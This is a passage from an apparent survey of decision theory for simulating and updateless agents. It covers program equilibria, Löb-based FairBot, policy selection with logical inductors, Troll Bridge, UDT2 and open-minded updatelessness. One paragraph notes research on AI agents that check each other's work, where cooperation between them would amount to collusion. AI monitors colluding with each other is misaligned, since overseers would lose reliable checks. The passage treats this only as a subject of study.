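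In an earlier paper, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which only one player can simulate the other, at a cost. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting a company's AI system manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, the company would defect so often that Alice walks away. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. Walking away is still an equilibrium, but there is also a better one:

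- The company's AI defects 7% of the time. Alice then averages $16,250 whether she pays for the simulation or trusts the AI blindly.
- Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. The company then averages $25,000 whether its AI cooperates or defects.

If simulation becomes cheaper, the company's AI defects less often in this equilibrium. Alice simulates just as often as before, because she still has to keep the company indifferent and its payoffs haven't changed. If someone pays Alice to simulate, she always does, and the company becomes the leader, as a driver does when the other can see his move. Simulation can also leave both players worse off, for example if they can cooperate only when the simulated player can keep something private.

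This isn't an iterated game, because Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always makes her best response to what she learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, her best response is always to defect, so simulating the other player wouldn't help. If she could commit to copying what she saw, and the other player knew this, he would do best to cooperate. The cooperation comes from her policy for using the simulation, and only one player needs to simulate.

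### Is each program both before and after the other?

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* orders decisions by whether one can depend on another. Two decisions can be independent, or one can depend on the other. In a program game, each decision can depend on the other, which the post calls a time loop.

The clearest case is an older version of FairBot that searches for proofs, like the agents in Arbital's introduction. It cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two of these programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem: if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

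1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The statement would then be true.
2. The system can prove step 1 by examining the programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
4. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

No program can search all possible proofs, so this version of FairBot can't be run. But Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works for programs that search only proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

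Such loops can have more than one consistent outcome. The post describes RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. By the same reasoning as above, two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot sounds more generous than FairBot. The outcome depends on which one the programs try to prove.

With the ε-grounded FairBot, each real program comes after a simulated copy of its opponent, which comes after a simulated copy of the program, and so on until the chain ends. Each player is both before and after the other only in the sense that its simulated copies come before the other's choice and its real program comes after the other's simulated copies. This can be described without a loop, and the picture of earlier rounds fits it better.

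But the two players don't have to use the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the version that searches for proofs, and each gets 3, even though the proof-searching version has no earlier rounds. So "iterated game" describes well how some of these programs reach cooperation, but cooperation in a single round doesn't always require an iterated game.

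### Too many equilibria

If simulation turns a single game into an iterated one, it also introduces the iterated game's bad equilibria. By the folk theorem for recursive joint simulation, the players can sustain any average payoffs they could jointly produce, provided each gets more than the lowest payoff the others can limit it to and *p* is close enough to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that lowest payoff is 1, so in one equilibrium the first agent always cooperates while the second cooperates only 40% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2. The first agent accepts this because, if it refused, the second would defect at every higher level. Mutual defection at every level also remains an equilibrium.

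Kovarik and colleagues don't expect such outcomes to be common in practice, because players have to hand their decisions to agents that the device can simulate, and would probably do so only if they expected to gain. But a player who would otherwise get 1 still gains by accepting 1.2. And abramdemski's argument doesn't require anyone to opt in, because agents can use each other's smaller cases as earlier rounds without asking.

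Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems for this reason, and suggested that players who know less about each other's programs might have fewer equilibria to choose from. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies such partial knowledge with programs that search for proofs. In its experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. More cooperation also emerged when programs that earned more became more common over time. The paper is mainly about AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation between those agents would be collusion, so a designer might want them to know less about each other.

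Players in an iterated game also influence what the others learn. Yoav Shoham and colleagues made this point in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, which abramdemski cites. A player who uses tit for tat responds to what the other has done and also teaches the other that she will punish defection. Doing both is usually wise, but it is hard to say what pursuing both aims at once means. Abramdemski complains that research on multi-agent learning mostly avoids this problem by using repeated play only to find equilibria of the one-shot game.

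A player can't learn the best strategy for an iterated game just by playing the whole game many times, because the repetitions form a longer iterated game in which the players can still teach each other. If only the other player forgot everything between repetitions, the two would no longer be in the same position, and if both forgot, neither could learn.

In Chicken, a driver may have to accept a crash to teach the other to swerve. Suppose she expects the other driver to go straight. If she goes straight too, she gets 0 in that round instead of the 1 she would get by swerving. But if this teaches the other driver to swerve from then on, she gets 4 instead of 1 in every later round. If each round is weighted *p* times as much as the one before, she gains overall when *p* is above 1/4. The other driver can make the same calculation, and if both try to teach, they keep crashing until one learns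 to swerve.

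## At what point in its reasoning should an agent choose its policy?

An agent that others can predict has to settle on a policy at some point in its reasoning. If it settles very early, it knows too little to choose well. If it waits until it has worked out what the others will do, it will treat their behaviour as fixed and give up the chance to influence it.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The standard test case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that comes from Gary Drescher. The predictor has little computing power and forecasts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how the agent reasons. The agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program, so it works out what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent but can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets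 $1,000.

With less computing power, the agent could not have learned the forecast. It could then have treated its own choice as evidence about what the opaque box contained, taken only that box and received $1,000,000.

Wei Dai described two related problems in an April 2010 email, which Dai later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In the first, Omega has simulated the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and filled the opaque box only if the simulated agent chose that box alone within that time. The real agent may use 10²⁰⁰ steps, but if it needs more than 10¹⁰⁰, the box is empty whatever it decides. In the second, the agent picks one of a million boxes. Omega has spent 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting the choice, using every shortcut it could find, and has put $1,000,000 in each box except the one it expects the agent to pick. Here the agent gains by being hard to predict, and it has 10⁵⁰ more steps than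 Omega had. Deciding quickly would help the agent in the first problem but could cost it the $1,000,000 in the second.

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) proposed an early way to make a powerful agent decide before it simulates its predictor. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box, and fills the box only if it finds such a proof. During its first *M* steps of reasoning, the agent follows a special rule: if it proves that the predictor has forecast that it will take one box, it takes both. This would make the forecast false, so if the agent and the predictor both reason soundly, the agent won't find such a proof in those steps. But it may still prove that the box is full *if* it takes one box, and it can act on that proof before it simulates the predictor.

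Nesov left proving that this works as an open problem. Dai asked in the comments how the agent would know which parts of the world to avoid predicting. The method also requires choosing an *M* that is large enough for the useful proof but too small for a full simulation.

### Two obstacles for agents that use logical inductors

Logical inductors are a natural basis for decisions because they learn to trust good predictors. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant explained why basing a decision theory on them is difficult.

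One obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and takes whichever amount the inductor's prices favour. A trader who starts with most of the market's money bets that taking the $10 would yield nothing. This moves the prices, so the agent takes the $5. The bet is void unless the agent takes the $10, so the trader gets the stake back and can repeat the bet in the next round. The agent may therefore go on taking the $5 for ever.

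The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes every action at random with a small probability. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10. But exploration only teaches the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. Garrabrant adds a predictor that has the same beliefs as the agent and pays the agent a much larger reward for being expected to take the $5. The predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so its forecast is the same whichever amount the agent takes in those rounds. The $10 therefore always looks $5 better, so the agent learns to take it and loses the large reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose opponent tries to imitate it learns to defect for the same reason.

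The other obstacle is that nobody knows how to make such an agent updateless about its computations. Garrabrant describes an agent that learns a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then chooses between $5 and $10. A much more powerful predictor doesn't know the bit but knows what the agent would do in either case. The agent gets a large reward if the bit is 1 and it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0 and the $10 on a 1. With a reward of $1,000, this averages $497.50 more than always taking the $10. But an agent that updates on the bit takes the $10 in both cases, because on a 0 it can no longer get the reward, and on a 1 it can't change what it would have done on a 0.

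Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. People who have no secret may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have one. Much of poker works the same way. A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned the bit, and using it to choose a policy, but a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to.

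### How policy selection works

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposed using the inductor's own early beliefs in place of the missing prior. In policy selection, an agent runs a reasoner briefly and uses its beliefs to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent will use the beliefs the reasoner reaches after running longer. The negotiator would do something similar if she spent the first five minutes of her free hour choosing a rule for how to use whatever she worked out in the other 55.

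Let Pₙ be the inductor's beliefs at stage *n*, and let *f* be a function that grows much more slowly than *n*, such as the logarithm. Sₙ is a set of policies, each of which is a program that reads Pₙ and outputs an action.

1. Run the inductor to the early stage *m* = *f*(*n*).
2. Choose the policy in Sₙ with the highest expected utility according to Pₘ.
3. Run the inductor on to stage *n*.
4. Give Pₙ to the chosen policy, and take the action it outputs.

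In symbols:

- bestₙ = argmax over *p* in Sₙ of Eₘ( U(*x*) | *f*(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p* )
- policyₙ = a random member of Sₙ if explorationₙ, otherwise bestₙ
- A(*n*) = policyₙ(Pₙ)

Here Eₘ is the expected value according to Pₘ, U(*x*) is the agent's utility in decision problem *x*, and A(*n*) is its action in problem *n*. If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, an agent that reasons to stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at about stage 20.

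The formula evaluates a typical problem *x* instead of *n* because *n* may be so large that, at stage *m*, no share yet exists for any sentence that mentions it. The early beliefs therefore concern all problems with the same early stage. This should do little harm, because the policy runs later and can take the details of problem *n* into account.

Exploration now applies to whole policies. The traders at stage *m* can't foresee this exploration, so they can't sustain a false belief with bets that are always void. But anyone who reasons far past stage *m* can repeat the agent's early computation and see which policy it has picked. The agent therefore learns what happens when it follows a policy predictably, which it could not learn from random actions.

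The set of policies has to grow with *n*, or it might never include the best one. If it grows too fast, most estimates will be inaccurate, and the policy with the highest estimate will usually be overrated. With slower growth, a trader can profit by betting against all the top-rated policies at once, which corrects their prices. abramdemski expected a suitable growth rate to exist but did not work it out.

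Choosing a policy at an early stage also substitutes for a theory of logical counterfactuals. At stage *m*, the agent knows neither its own choice nor the predictor's forecast, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities to estimate each policy's consequences. These estimates depend on the stage, though, and abramdemski concluded in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that no stage gives the uniquely correct ones.

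### Problems that an early choice of policy solves

In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the agent reasons to stage *n*, the predictor reasons only to an earlier stage *g*(*n*), and the agent chooses its policy at stage *f*(*n*). If *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), the predictor can repeat the computation that selects the policy and respond to the result. The agent's beliefs at stage *f*(*n*) reflect this, so it chooses a policy of taking one box. By stage *n* it knows that the box is full, but it still takes one box because its policy doesn't depend on that knowledge.

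The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If the predictor fills the box whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box, the agent should take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. An agent that did so 96% of the time would average $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability, the agent should always take one box.

When Omega asks for money because of a digit of pi, an agent that uses policy selection learns to pay if it can't yet compute the digit at stage *m*. With a slower *f*, the agent also learns to pay when the digit is easier to compute. But it then takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take seriously what abramdemski calls "crazier possibilities".

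In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends an agent a letter demanding money, say $1,000, if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster is going to happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $1,000,000. An agent that decides after reading the letter may be tempted to pay, because everyone who receives the letter and pays is spared the disaster. However, paying doesn't make the disaster any less likely.

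| Policy | When the letter arrives | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | Only before a disaster | $10,000 |
| **Pay** | Only when there will be no disaster | $10,990 |

An agent that compares the two policies before it knows about any letter sees that refusing is better by $990.

In another case, a creator wants an agent to plant flowers, and runs it only if its code shows that it will. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant them, but if it chooses its policy before inferring its own existence, it decides to plant. Choosing early works only if the agent's starting information doesn't already reveal that it exists. If it starts with axioms about itself or sensory data, even the earliest stage may be too late.

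Games between equals are less clear. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, abramdemski considered NicerBot, a policy of cooperating slightly more often than one expects the other player to. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), suppose that NicerBot adds five percentage points and its expectations are accurate. The best reply is then to cooperate 95% of the time, which averages 3.1, slightly more than the 3 that two NicerBots would each get by cooperating fully. *Predictable Exploration* describes a more serious weakness, which is that a shrewd opponent can refuse to cooperate until NicerBot learns to offer better terms.

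### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The troll lets it pass if it crosses because it judges crossing to be best.

An agent whose early beliefs are against crossing will cross only when it explores. The bridge blows up every time, which seems to confirm that crossing is a bad idea. But even an agent that starts with favourable beliefs should eventually stop crossing, because of an argument that uses Löb's theorem:

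1. Suppose the agent has found a proof by stage *m* that crossing yields 0.
2. The best policy according to its early beliefs is then to stay. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does yield 0.
4. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing yields 0" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing yields 0.
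5. From then on, it stays on its side of the bridge except when it explores.

Step 2 requires *m* to be late enough that the inductor's prices reflect the proof. A slower *f* only postpones the problem, because *m* keeps growing and the agent eventually finds the proof. The size of the loss doesn't matter, as long as being blown up is at least slightly worse than staying.

abramdemski had not checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money wanted to cross. The reply was that such a trader would go broke at once if the inductor gives every proved sentence a price of $1 straight away. If prices only approach $1 quickly, the delay might block the argument.

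Another objection was that the result depends on what the agent is coded to do when it finds no reason to act either way. *Troll Bridge* answered that the troll can adapt to the code by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". It would also be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail of its code.

According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), looser logical reasoning can happen to block the proof. The same post considers a harsher troll, which also blows up the bridge under any agent that has no record of successful crossings. No agent could build such a record, so refusing to cross would not be a mistake. In the original problem, the agent could cross safely.

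### Choosing the early stage

Most of the successes depend on a good choice of *f*. The agent should choose its policy after its beliefs are sensible but before it learns the facts it shouldn't react to. abramdemski called policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on where that point is.

In an invented example, an agent facing Agent Simulates Predictor can choose its policy at stage 1, 2 or 3. If the policy is sensible, the agent takes one box and wins $1,000,000; otherwise it takes both and wins $1,000. At stage 3, the agent works out the predictor's forecast.

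| Agent chooses at | Probability of a sensible policy | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | 0.5 | $500,500 |
| **Stage 2** | 0.7 | $700,300 |
| **Stage 3** | 0 (the forecast is known) | $1,000 |

According to the table, the agent does best by choosing at stage 2, but it doesn't know in advance that it will learn the forecast at stage 3 and not at stage 2. If it can estimate the probability of learning the forecast at stage 2, it should go on to that stage when the probability is below 2/7, or about 29%. However, it has to make this estimate at stage 1, with beliefs that lead to a sensible policy only half the time.

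Richard Ngo suggested in the comments on abramdemski's post that the first decision could be made even earlier. The inductor would run to stage *f*(*f*(*n*)), and its beliefs at that stage would determine how to use its beliefs at stage *f*(*n*), which would in turn determine how to use those at stage *n*. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm and *n* = 1,000,000, the first decision would come at about stage 4.

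In the example, a stage 0 would decide when the agent chooses its policy. Suppose stage 0 either correctly picks stage 2 or mistakenly lets the agent run on to stage 3. If it is right half the time, the agent averages $350,650, which is less than it would get by always choosing at stage 1. To improve on that, stage 0 would have to be right more than five times in seven, or about 71% of the time. It would then pick the stage more reliably than stage 2 picks the policy, despite having done less computation. Stage 0 could avoid the risk by always picking stage 1, but the agent would then do no better than if it always chose at stage 1 without a stage 0.

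Martín Soto made the general point in reply to Ngo that adding levels gives more protection against harmful knowledge but also leaves more to a very early, and therefore foolish, reasoner. Soto considers the problem "fundamentally unsolvable" in full generality, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought for a long time, and so learned that information, or started with the right beliefs by luck. The remaining question is which choices of *f* tend to work in our world.

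Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like the digit of pi at the start and decide immediately how to handle them. abramdemski answered that the agent's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise such problems. abramdemski also replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too many facts may hand control to beings that we don't think exist. If it reacts to too many, it may miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

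*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of a discussion with abramdemski, gives a partial criterion. Suppose Omega will ask the agent for $1 if a certain bit is 0, and will pay the agent $2 if the bit is 1 and the agent would have paid had it been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time.

- If the agent doesn't look and decides to pay, it averages $0.50.
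- If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth $1.25 on average. If it sees a 0, paying would lose $0.25 on average, so it refuses. Overall, it averages $0.625.

Looking at the auxiliary bit before choosing a policy helps the agent if Omega leaves that bit unchanged when working out what the agent would have done on a 0. If Omega changes the auxiliary bit to 0 as well, the agent does better to choose before it looks. So the agent should learn everything that the predictor holds fixed in its calculation before choosing a policy. This is Good's theorem with policies in place of acts. But to apply it, the agent has to work out what the predictor holds fixed, and it may compute too much in doing so.

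For a digit of pi, there may be no clear answer. A logical inductor has traders that calculate pi in many ways, some of them hard to recognize. If Omega imagines a different digit by altering only the obvious calculations, Omega's forecast will depend on how the agent does arithmetic. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this version of the problem unfair for that reason.

### An agent that chooses when to stop

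An agent could decide as it goes along when to choose its policy, instead of fixing the early stage in advance. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory developed in this direction. Version 1.0 picks one action at a time, judging it by the agent's prior beliefs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows the weakness of this version with an agent that presses a red or a green button twice and forgets the first press in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other press is green, it presses red both times and gets $5. Version 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once, so it presses green twice.

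Dai proposed version 2, or UDT2, in January 2011. It was meant for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one agent has so much computing power that it simulates the other and then defects. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to turn itself into, and it takes into account how long it has been thinking:

1. One part of the agent keeps improving its beliefs about mathematics.
2. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts this part and asks, for each program it could become, what would follow if it became that program now.
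3. It becomes the program with the highest expected utility. One of the options is to go on thinking until the next interruption.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weaker agent could become a program K that simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both become K within a time limit. A stronger agent that simulates the weaker one then learns that it will face defection unless it also becomes K in time, so it has a reason to do so and cooperate.

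Dai thought that UDT2 also solved Agent Simulates Predictor and the two problems from the 2010 email, but was "not very happy with it currently" when reposting the idea. abramdemski regards UDT2 as close to policy selection but not precisely defined. The two also differ less in timing than they seem to, because an agent using policy selection can choose the policy of thinking longer before it settles on anything else.

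That choice is only as good as the beliefs behind it, as abramdemski explained in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). For UDT2 to work well, the agent's early beliefs must at least include a correct estimate of how poor they are, so that it doesn't settle on a policy too quickly. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at early stages. In the three-stage example, an agent that overrates its judgement at stage 1 stops there, and one that wrongly believes it is safe at stage 2 may continue to stage 3. Ideally, the early beliefs would allow for everything later computation might reveal, so that a policy chosen early would respond well to all of it, but nobody has found such beliefs.

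### Would the agent want to replace its policy?

Demski and his co-authors proved that version 1.1 of updateless decision theory is reflectively consistent, meaning that it never recommends its own replacement. Their theorem assumes that a policy's outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent could then achieve the same outcome without modifying itself, by following a policy that produces the same behaviour. That policy was already among its options, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

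The assumption excludes Dai's problem with the 10¹⁰⁰ steps, because two agents that both take one box get different amounts if one thinks for too long. Demski and colleagues also call their result unsatisfying because a version 1.1 agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in one huge computation, which isn't feasible for a powerful agent. Real agents have to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

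With policy selection, an agent can keep thinking about its situation after choosing a policy, but it doesn't reconsider the policy itself. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski expected that a chosen policy would seldom have reason to replace itself with another of similar speed, because it could consult the inductor's later beliefs about what the other policy would do, and do that. However, the agent chose its policy early, and nothing ensures that this policy will search for better ones or recognise them.

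### When other agents also choose early

In Chicken, a driver who chooses a policy early has an advantage over one who adapts to it. By 2019, abramdemski doubted that choosing early would work if both agents did it. If each tries to choose before the other, both have less and less time to choose.

Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing a single action. With two actions and ten possible pieces of information, an agent has 1,024 policies to compare, and it has to compare them with poorer beliefs than it would have if it waited.

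In a game with several equilibria, the agent also needs some idea of which one the others expect. According to abramdemski, agents normally learn this from similar games, which an agent can't do if it chooses its policy before it has learned anything. It could commit to following whatever custom it later discovers, but this helps only if the others have made the same choice, and its early beliefs give it little reason to think they have. People can often rely on shared assumptions because they have all learned from the same world, but two agents that set aside what they have learned may have quite different beliefs.

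A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), an introduction to acausal trade, draws a similar distinction. In acausal trade, parties that can't communicate each do something the other wants because of what they can infer about each other. The commenter says that updateless policy selection is the best way to exploit coordination that already exists, for example between the same agent at different times, but that it doesn't help establish coordination between agents that haven't yet thought about each other.

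The commenter suggests that agents have to let some shared computation influence their policies for that to happen. This could be a contract in the form of a program that chooses one policy for everybody who signs it. Each agent would decide whether to sign based on its values, without knowing the specific consequences, since these depend on who else signs. The contract would examine the situation and choose the policy only after the agents had signed. Signing is a reaction to something the agent has computed, so an agent that has already fixed its policy can sign only if that policy allows it. The agents would still have to decide how long to think before signing.

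## Can an agent keep learning after it has chosen a policy?

An updateless agent can keep learning after it has chosen a policy, because it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. In the counterfactual mugging, it can look at the coin as closely as it likes and still hand over the $100. Martín Soto, in an essay on the limits of updatelessness, described an agent that chooses its policy early as scared to learn more, in case this made it give way to agents that had committed themselves first. Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, except when some perverse agent punishes others merely for having learned something and itself loses by doing so.

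Soto agreed, and admitted that "scared" was something of a caricature for lay readers. The real choice is whether to let an action depend on a given fact. If the negotiator will demand the same share whatever she finds out tonight, learning that the buyer means to hold out does her no harm. But then she also can't accept less if she learns that his bank has forbidden him to pay more. Letting her demand depend on what she learns would help her in that case but let him exploit her in others.

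She has to make this choice before she knows the facts, so it rests on her early beliefs. According to Soto, no rule for making it works well for every set of early beliefs. Agents with different early beliefs may also choose policies that clash. For example, two drivers who each start out confident that the other will swerve may both decide to ignore any later sign that the other won't.

A commenter made the same point Yudkowsky had made to Dai, that an agent can always do what it would have done in ignorance, though that may be a bad choice.

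### Partial updatelessness

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not about others. Suppose the negotiator might learn three things tonight: her own production costs, the price of a rival product, and whether the buyer means to hold out. She can commit to ignoring any combination of these, which gives her eight options, from ignoring nothing to ignoring all three. Some options are more updateless than others, but ignoring only her costs is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the buyer's intentions, so the options can't all be ranked on a single scale.

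If the agent knew exactly where each fact would be useful, it could often get the benefits of both learning the fact and ignoring it. In Soto's example, an agent expects to need a digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks for it. The agent can commit to computing the digit on the show, answering, and forgetting it. If Omega later offers the bet on that digit, the agent is still uncertain and willing to pay.

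Real agents seldom know in advance which situations they will meet, or even which facts they could learn. An agent therefore can't list every fact it wants to ignore, so it needs a general rule, such as "ignore anything about what the other side intends". But it can't fully foresee which facts the rule will cover, and if it studies the rule more closely to find out, it may learn the facts it wanted to ignore.

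### Planned and unplanned observations

UDT1.01, a variant of updateless decision theory, distinguishes observations an agent can plan for from those it can't. An observation is planned if the agent's policy already contains a response to it. In Chicken, a driver can write a table that gives her move for each thing she might see the other driver do. To choose between such tables, however, she has to estimate how well he can predict her and what each table would earn her. These estimates also act as observations, because different estimates would change her choice, but her table has no row for them.

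She could try to add the results of her own calculations to the table. If she will make ten yes-or-no observations on the road, a complete table has 2¹⁰ rows, or 1,024. If she also plans for ten yes-or-no calculation results, it has more than a million. To fill in the larger table, she has to work out what each response would lead to, and this produces further results she hasn't planned for. Even for the smaller table, a fairly simple model of how her behaviour in each situation affects every other situation takes about a million numbers.

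An agent's reactions to the results of long computations are therefore mostly unplanned, because it needs many of those results before it can make a good plan. In policy selection, too, the chosen policy specifies how to respond to the inductor's later beliefs, but the agent chooses that policy by reacting, without a plan, to the inductor's early beliefs.

### When is it better to wait?

If an agent can plan for everything it will observe, and its plan doesn't affect what it observes, waiting gains it nothing. Let *x* be the observation, *y* the action, *f* the payoff and *g* a policy that assigns an action to each observation. Then:

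E[ max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*) ] = max over *g* of E[ *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) ]

The left side is the value of waiting to see *x* and then picking the best action. The right side is the value of picking the best policy now. The two are equal because the policy can prescribe that same action for each *x*. If a predictor responds to the policy, choosing it now can be better than waiting. But a policy table has no entry for an observation the agent didn't plan for, so the agent's action can depend on that observation only if the agent leaves some of the choice until later.

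For an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, the argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. When the agent chooses later, it will pick the action it then rates highest. It will rate that action at least as high as any action it could pick now.
2. So the agent should now expect the rating of its later choice to be at least as high as the later rating of any particular action.
3. In the long run, the inductor's present estimate for an action agrees with what it expects its later estimate to be.
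4. The agent should therefore expect to do at least as well by waiting as by taking the action that looks best now.

This is Good's theorem with further thinking in place of free evidence. The argument requires a fairly small set of actions, and step 3 holds only in the limit. The most doubtful condition is that committing to an action now must be worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign to that action later if it waits.

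This condition fails when an opponent can see commitments but can't foresee the results of longer thought. Suppose a driver can throw out her steering wheel now, and the other driver will swerve if she does and go straight if she doesn't. Going straight is worth 4 to her if she commits to it now, and 0 if she decides on it a minute later. The condition also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be predictably wrong, for example because its later self will overlook the special power of early commitments.

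*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that Good's theorem also requires that the agent later carries out its own plans and that its prior is a proper probability distribution, even when there are infinitely many possibilities.

UDT1.01 tries to keep the benefits of waiting by using different beliefs for different effects of an action:

- For the action's ordinary consequences, the agent uses its present beliefs.
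- For effects on earlier events, such as what a predictor has put in a box, it uses the beliefs of the past self that expected those effects.
- For effects in situations that might have arisen but didn't, such as heads in the counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which situation would arise.

Another term corrects for mistakes that the past self expected the present one to make. The agent adds up all these effects, so its past selves don't have a veto. If it discovers that the whole world is at stake, it may break a promise that its earlier self thought was worth a human life.

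The designer showed, under some strong assumptions, that adding a little UDT1.01 to whatever an agent currently does is at least as good as adding a little of any other algorithm. But attempts to run UDT1.01 on the beliefs of a logical inductor ran into several problems, so the result doesn't yet cover logical inductors, which are the best available model of learning from long computations.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

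Sometimes an agent discovers a possibility it had never conceived of, like a player who learns of a rule halfway through a board game. This differs from knowing about a calculation but not having done it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) asked what an updateless agent should do after such a discovery. They were concerned that advanced AI systems might be under pressure to commit themselves before they had thought of everything relevant. A closed-minded agent keeps to its old policy, while an open-minded one follows the policy its earlier self should have chosen if it had been aware of the possibilities discovered since.

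The agent rates a policy σ by its expected utility, U(σ) = Σ *p*(σ → *o*) *u*(*o*), where *p*(σ → *o*) is the probability that following σ leads to outcome *o*, and *u*(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. The agent meets the criterion of Macé and colleagues if it does two things whenever it becomes aware of something new:

1. It replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, given all the possibilities it is now aware of.
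2. From then on, it follows the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior, among the policies that agree with what it has already done.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor. She sees the predictor's move before she makes her own, but a normal predictor foresees her policy and goes straight only if she would swerve in response. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it goes straight, and −10 if they crash. If she knows only of normal predictors, her best policy is always to go straight. Then she sees the predictor go straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and go straight whatever she does.

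Suppose Alice now thinks she should have given probability *p* to a crazy predictor. The policy of always going straight then has an expected utility of −10*p*, and giving way has −1, so she should give way if *p* is above 1/10. This differs from ordinary updating because she doesn't count the move she has just seen as evidence. If *p* is 5%, she goes straight into a predictor she can tell is crazy, because that policy had the higher expected utility at the start.

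With *p* at one half, the two kinds of Alice fare as follows:

| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed-minded: goes straight** | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| **Open-minded: gives way** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice does better on average but loses 1 to the normal predictor, which goes straight because this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a version of Alice that never changes her policy when the change would let others exploit her this way. This version never loses to the normal predictor, but she crashes into the crazy one. No version can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from exploitation, and Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal one.

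A reader objected that an agent can expect future updates only to match its present beliefs. One of the proposal's originators replied in the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness* that open-minded agents needn't violate the version of this principle that applies to growing awareness. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes such a version, proposed by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson in 2021, which says that an agent's present probability for something should equal the average probability it expects to have after its awareness grows. An agent can satisfy this principle and still need a rule for what to do when a specific new possibility occurs to it.

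The proposal doesn't specify what prior the agent should have had. One popular idea is to keep the ratios between the old possibilities, so that if Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow, she still does after thinking of hail. But this doesn't determine how likely she should think hail is, and sometimes a new possibility is a reason to change the old ratios. Macé and colleagues also set aside logical uncertainty, so their criterion doesn't cover how an agent should treat the result of a calculation. And an open-minded agent may later want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others find a fixed policy easier to predict.

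### Early beliefs that never lose their weight

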